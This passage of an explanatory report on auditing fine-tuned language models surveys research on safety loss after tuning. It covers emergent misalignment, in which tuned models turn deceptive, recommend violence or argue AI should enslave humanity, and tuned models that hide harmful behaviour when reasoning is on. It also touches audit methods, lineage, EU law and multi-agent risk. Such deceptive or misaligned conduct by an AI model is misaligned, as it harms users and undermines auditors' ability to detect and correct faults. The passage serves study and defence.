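| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other skills, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

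These models are old, and Alpaca trains a model to comply with all kinds of requests, which training on discharge letters does not do. Newer studies find smaller and less consistent effects. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight previously published versions of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's chat version. The eight scored an average of 4.9 points lower on a 100-point safety scale. One of them was Meta's raw model from before its chat training, and without it the average drop is 3.1 points.

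Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2, and the version with that loss had been trained on a content-safety data set. Safety did not fall on average among four versions of Qwen3 1.7B, but these models refused harmless requests more often.

The safety of medical models is just as hard to predict. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and the medical model committed fewer safety violations in only seven pairs. The UltraMedical models improved on their Llama counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM did worse than theirs. An auditor who knows only that a hospital tuned a safe base model on medical text can't tell whether the tuning made it more or less safe.

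### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one bad habit can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, for example, and argued that AI should enslave humanity.

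The same insecure code had little effect when the user requested it for educational purposes. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code, not just from the code itself.

Other models react much less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers in nine open models from 0.07% to 0.68%. Despite this roughly tenfold increase, an auditor who asked only 100 questions would have about a 50% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

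The broadest recent comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect, and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behavior before tuning and r′ the rate after, their score is

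shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before tuning and 75% after scores 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 25 percentage points out of a possible 50. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
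| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but Gemma 4 still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because its unusual design meant the adapters left an important part of most of its layers untouched. Ministral also lost about seven points of general ability, which may explain some of its errors. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

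Their results also suggest that auditors shouldn't rely on the original eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, the shift was close to zero. A hospital whose doctors have checked its thousand letters is therefore less at risk from emergent misalignment than from an ordinary weakening of refusals. Emergent misalignment is a greater risk for a company that trains on records nobody has read, such as years of chats in which staff gave customers bad advice.

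Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that the base model already contains something like a villain's character, learned from its training text, and that tuning on bad examples strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a small set of directions in a model's internal signals. Removing those directions throughout tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made the answers more coherent. Adding them to an untouched model made it misaligned without any training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal signals before tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterward, which also suggests the base model matters.

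A provider could build this kind of removal into its tuning service, where it controls the training. An auditor should still test the result. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some remedies only hide the problem until a prompt resembles the training data.

### Lineage

An auditor needs a tuned model's lineage, the record of what it was built from and how, to know which tests apply. Recalls also depend on lineage, because if researchers find a dangerous fault in a base model, somebody has to find every version that may have inherited it.

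Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face by following tags from parent to child. The site adds these tags when uploaders state which model a new one came from. In one tree, a base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Long chains matter in practice, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their base.

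Information about a model is often lost when people build new models from it. Laufer and colleagues found that the model card, the page that describes a model's uses and limits, is on average about half as long for a derived model (the child) as for the model it was built from (the parent). About 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. In 15% of the parent-child pairs they examined, the license changed, usually to a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma license forbids certain uses, but many people have republished Gemma derivatives under licenses with no such limits. A company that reads only the child's license may not know that the restrictions exist.

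Han and Takahashi checked whether public model cards give the details an auditor would want. They collected 2,688 public derivatives of four small base models, kept the 1,298 whose cards mentioned tuning or safety, and had a language model read those cards. Only 362 identified the training data, 147 included any safety information, and 65 covered the task, the method, the data and safety. Some of the safety notes were for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Anyone can publish a harmful adapter under an innocent description, so companies should treat a downloaded adapter as they would any software from an unknown source.

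A tag that names only the parent model also leaves out too much. Thomson Reuters changed its model's values in an intermediate version, Snowdon, before teaching it law. The tag "built from Qwen3.5" would omit that step, which is the one most relevant to the model's political answers. A useful record would name the exact version of each parent, the training data and method at each step, and the tests run afterward.

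Public tags can't cover private models, but the problem is more manageable because many tuned models share a few base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by February 2026, 69% of new public derivatives of the main open models came from Qwen. Careful tests of a few Qwen models would give auditors a starting point for most of these derivatives, but a fault in Qwen could also be shared by most of them.

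### Cheaper audits

An auditor who has already tested the base model can concentrate on what changed in the tuned version. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions. The base model gets 20 wrong. The tuned version corrects five of those but makes 20 new mistakes, so it gets 35 wrong, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Only the 25 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect this difference. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about √25 / 1,000, or 0.5 points, so the increase is three times the standard error. If the auditor had given each model a different set of questions, the standard error would be about 0.73 points, and the same increase would be only about twice the standard error.

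Kaplan built a short test on this principle. For each of two traits, one of which was whether a model accepts being shut down or modified, he wrote 30 questions with six versions of each. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. He first compared two samples from the same model to see how much the results varied by chance. The test could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The AI judge didn't have to be perfect, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

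Kaplan also found that a harmfully tuned model can pass a test when it reasons before answering. He tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until about 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer who tests a tuned model with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could deploy a model that behaves much worse than it did in testing. Kaplan studied only two small models, but testing both ways takes little extra effort.

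Short tests need to report each behavior separately. In an early version of Kaplan's test, the average over seven traits stayed the same while individual traits changed. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for checking and repairing tuned models, also warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary.

An auditor with access to both sets of weights can also compare the models' internal states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through a base model and its tuned version, and averaged the difference in their internal signals over the first few tokens. They then used the difference in two ways:

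- They translated it into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "high".
- They added an enlarged copy of it to the tuned model's signals. Asked for a joke about a barista, that same model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the general aim for 91% of 33 tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

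Auditors could use the method to check a supplier's claim that it trained a model only on discharge letters, but the method works best on very narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents generally failed. Careful companies already add general text to prevent forgetting, so their models would show weaker traces. A dishonest supplier could add it specifically to weaken the traces.

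Auditors can also screen the training data before anyone trains on it. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions, although GPT-4 caught all of them when asked. A better filter would stop the worst data but would remove nothing from Alpaca. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each example by how much it is likely to weaken the model's safety, however harmless it looks. Outsiders often can't read the data, though. The hospital, for example, would have to run the screen itself because its letters describe real patients.

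Like a test, a single safety repair can be used on many models tuned from the same base. Han and Takahashi compared a base model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, turned the difference into a small adapter, and added it to many versions of that base without further training. On the Llama versions, the adapter raised safety scores by an average of 8.5 points with little effect on other abilities. The Qwen versions also became safer, but they lost more general ability and needlessly refused more requests. Each adapter works on only one family of models, so the owner has to know which family a model comes from to choose the right one.

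### An audit of a thousand models

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 tuned models. A full test costs $2,000 per model, as in the earlier example, so testing all of them would cost $2 million. A short before-and-after test costs $20 per model. Suppose also that 50 of the models are unsafe, that the full test detects all of them, and that the short test flags 80% of unsafe models and 4% of safe ones.

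The auditor gives the short test to every model and the full test to a random 100. Those 100 contain about five unsafe models. The other 900 contain about 45, and the short test flags 36 of them, along with 34 safe models. The auditor then gives those 70 the full test too.

| Step | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short test on every model | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Full test on a random sample | 100 | $200,000 |
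| Full test on flagged models outside the sample | 70 | $140,000 |
| Total | | $360,000 |

The audit finds 41 of the 50 unsafe models for 18% of the price. Nine stay in service.

Only the random sample can reveal how many unsafe models the short test misses, although it finds just five unsafe models for $200,000 while the flagged group yields 36 for $140,000. If reasoning hid most of the changes, as it did in Kaplan's experiment, the short test might flag only 20% of unsafe models, finding nine of the 45 and missing 36. Auditors could not detect this from the flagged group alone, but they could from the random sample, because most of the unsafe models that the full test found there would have passed the short test.

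Five cases are too few to estimate the short test's detection rate precisely, though. If the test catches four of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many of the thousand models are unsafe, from 16 to 113. Auditors could pool results from several providers to narrow these ranges.

The auditor should also fully test the most heavily used models, whether or not they fall in the random sample. In the traffic that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, five adapters received over 70% of the requests for one base model. Testing five models costs $10,000, and a fault in one of them would affect far more people than a fault in a rarely used adapter.

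### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* keeps the threshold from the 2025 guidelines: a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The FAQ says this will happen only in exceptional cases, and it limits the company's duties to the modification.

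The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the one-third threshold is only indicative, and that the main question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and courts could interpret the Act differently.

Applying the threshold to the hospital's adapter is easy. For an ordinary model, training takes roughly

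computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a given model, the comparison therefore depends only on the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion. Three passes over a thousand letters of 1,500 tokens each come to 4.5 million tokens, about a millionth of the threshold, so no such adapter would make the hospital a provider, even if it trained a new one every day for centuries.

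Continued pre-training comes closer to the threshold but usually still falls short. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens to continue pre-training a Qwen3.5 model. Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion. If Qwen3.5 was trained on at least as many, the threshold would be at least 12 trillion tokens, or 60 times what Thomson Reuters used at that stage. Thomson Reuters' later training would also count, but it would have to be very large to make up the difference.

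The result can change if the modifier doesn't know how much computation training the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't estimate this figure should set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is in the lower category, would reach that limit at about 700 billion tokens. If it knew the model's training history, it could use 5 trillion, so good lineage records can spare a company legal duties.

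Under the guidelines, a developer that tunes its own model never creates a new one. If OpenAI tuned a thousand versions for its own purposes, it would be responsible for all of them as one model. If a thousand hospitals each tuned an open-weight model, probably none of them would become a provider, and the original developer might never hear of their versions.

The amount of computation used to tune a model is a poor predictor of how dangerous the result will be. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the share of harmful instructions it fully obeyed rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. A legal test based on computation alone would miss such a case, while one based on changes in risk could cover it. But a low computation threshold would make thousands of small companies prepare documents about harmless adapters. A better rule might require anyone who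 offers a tuned model to the public to run a short safety test before and after tuning.

The Act also regulates AI systems by how people use them, so the hospital may have duties that don't depend on how much training it did. The ALFIE research project's article *EU AI Act implementation* says that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision, delays some requirements and simplifies others for smaller organizations.

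The duties on model providers are already in force, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers apply to the companies that make base models. Oversight of most tuned versions will depend on the rules for particular uses and on what customers demand in their contracts.

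### Risks from many models acting together

Models that each pass an audit can still cause harm together. Suppose the hospital's letter-writing model leaves out any drug that a patient should keep taking unchanged, because its doctors prefer short letters. A pharmacy's model reads the letter, treats the missing drug as canceled, and stops the prescription. Both models did what their owners had tested them to do. With a thousand models, an auditor would have 499,500 pairs to test, and there are far more groups of three or more.

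Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level general intelligence may first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, rather than in a single model. They call this "patchwork AGI". One agent might plan a project, then delegate the searching, coding and payments to others. Tests of the individual agents could miss what the group can do, and a developer might not know that its model had become part of such a group.

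Their proposed remedy is to have agents trade in "sandbox economies", markets with enforceable rules and limited connections to the outside world. Agents would have reputations to lose, and overseers could inspect records of the agents' actions. This resembles how governments supervise banks, which can each look sound while the banking system as a whole is fragile.

Ngo doubts that weak services could be combined to rival a unified agent, which is also a good objection to the patchwork forecast. If he is right, a single strong model will reach any dangerous level of ability before a group of weak ones does, and auditors should spend most of their effort on the strong model. But the smaller risk in the pharmacy example would remain, because it doesn't require either model to be very intelligent.

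The proposed markets can control only the agents that trade inside them, and anyone with an open-weight model can run it elsewhere. Rules would work best where agents need something that a regulated company controls, such as a bank account or access to medical records.

Copies of one steerable model, working under different instructions, could misread one another's output in the same way, so the risk doesn't depend on tuning. Specialization makes oversight harder mainly because the models have different owners, so no single company sees the whole exchange. The hospital and the pharmacy could start by testing their two models together on a few hundred real letters and keeping a shared record of every prescription the models change.
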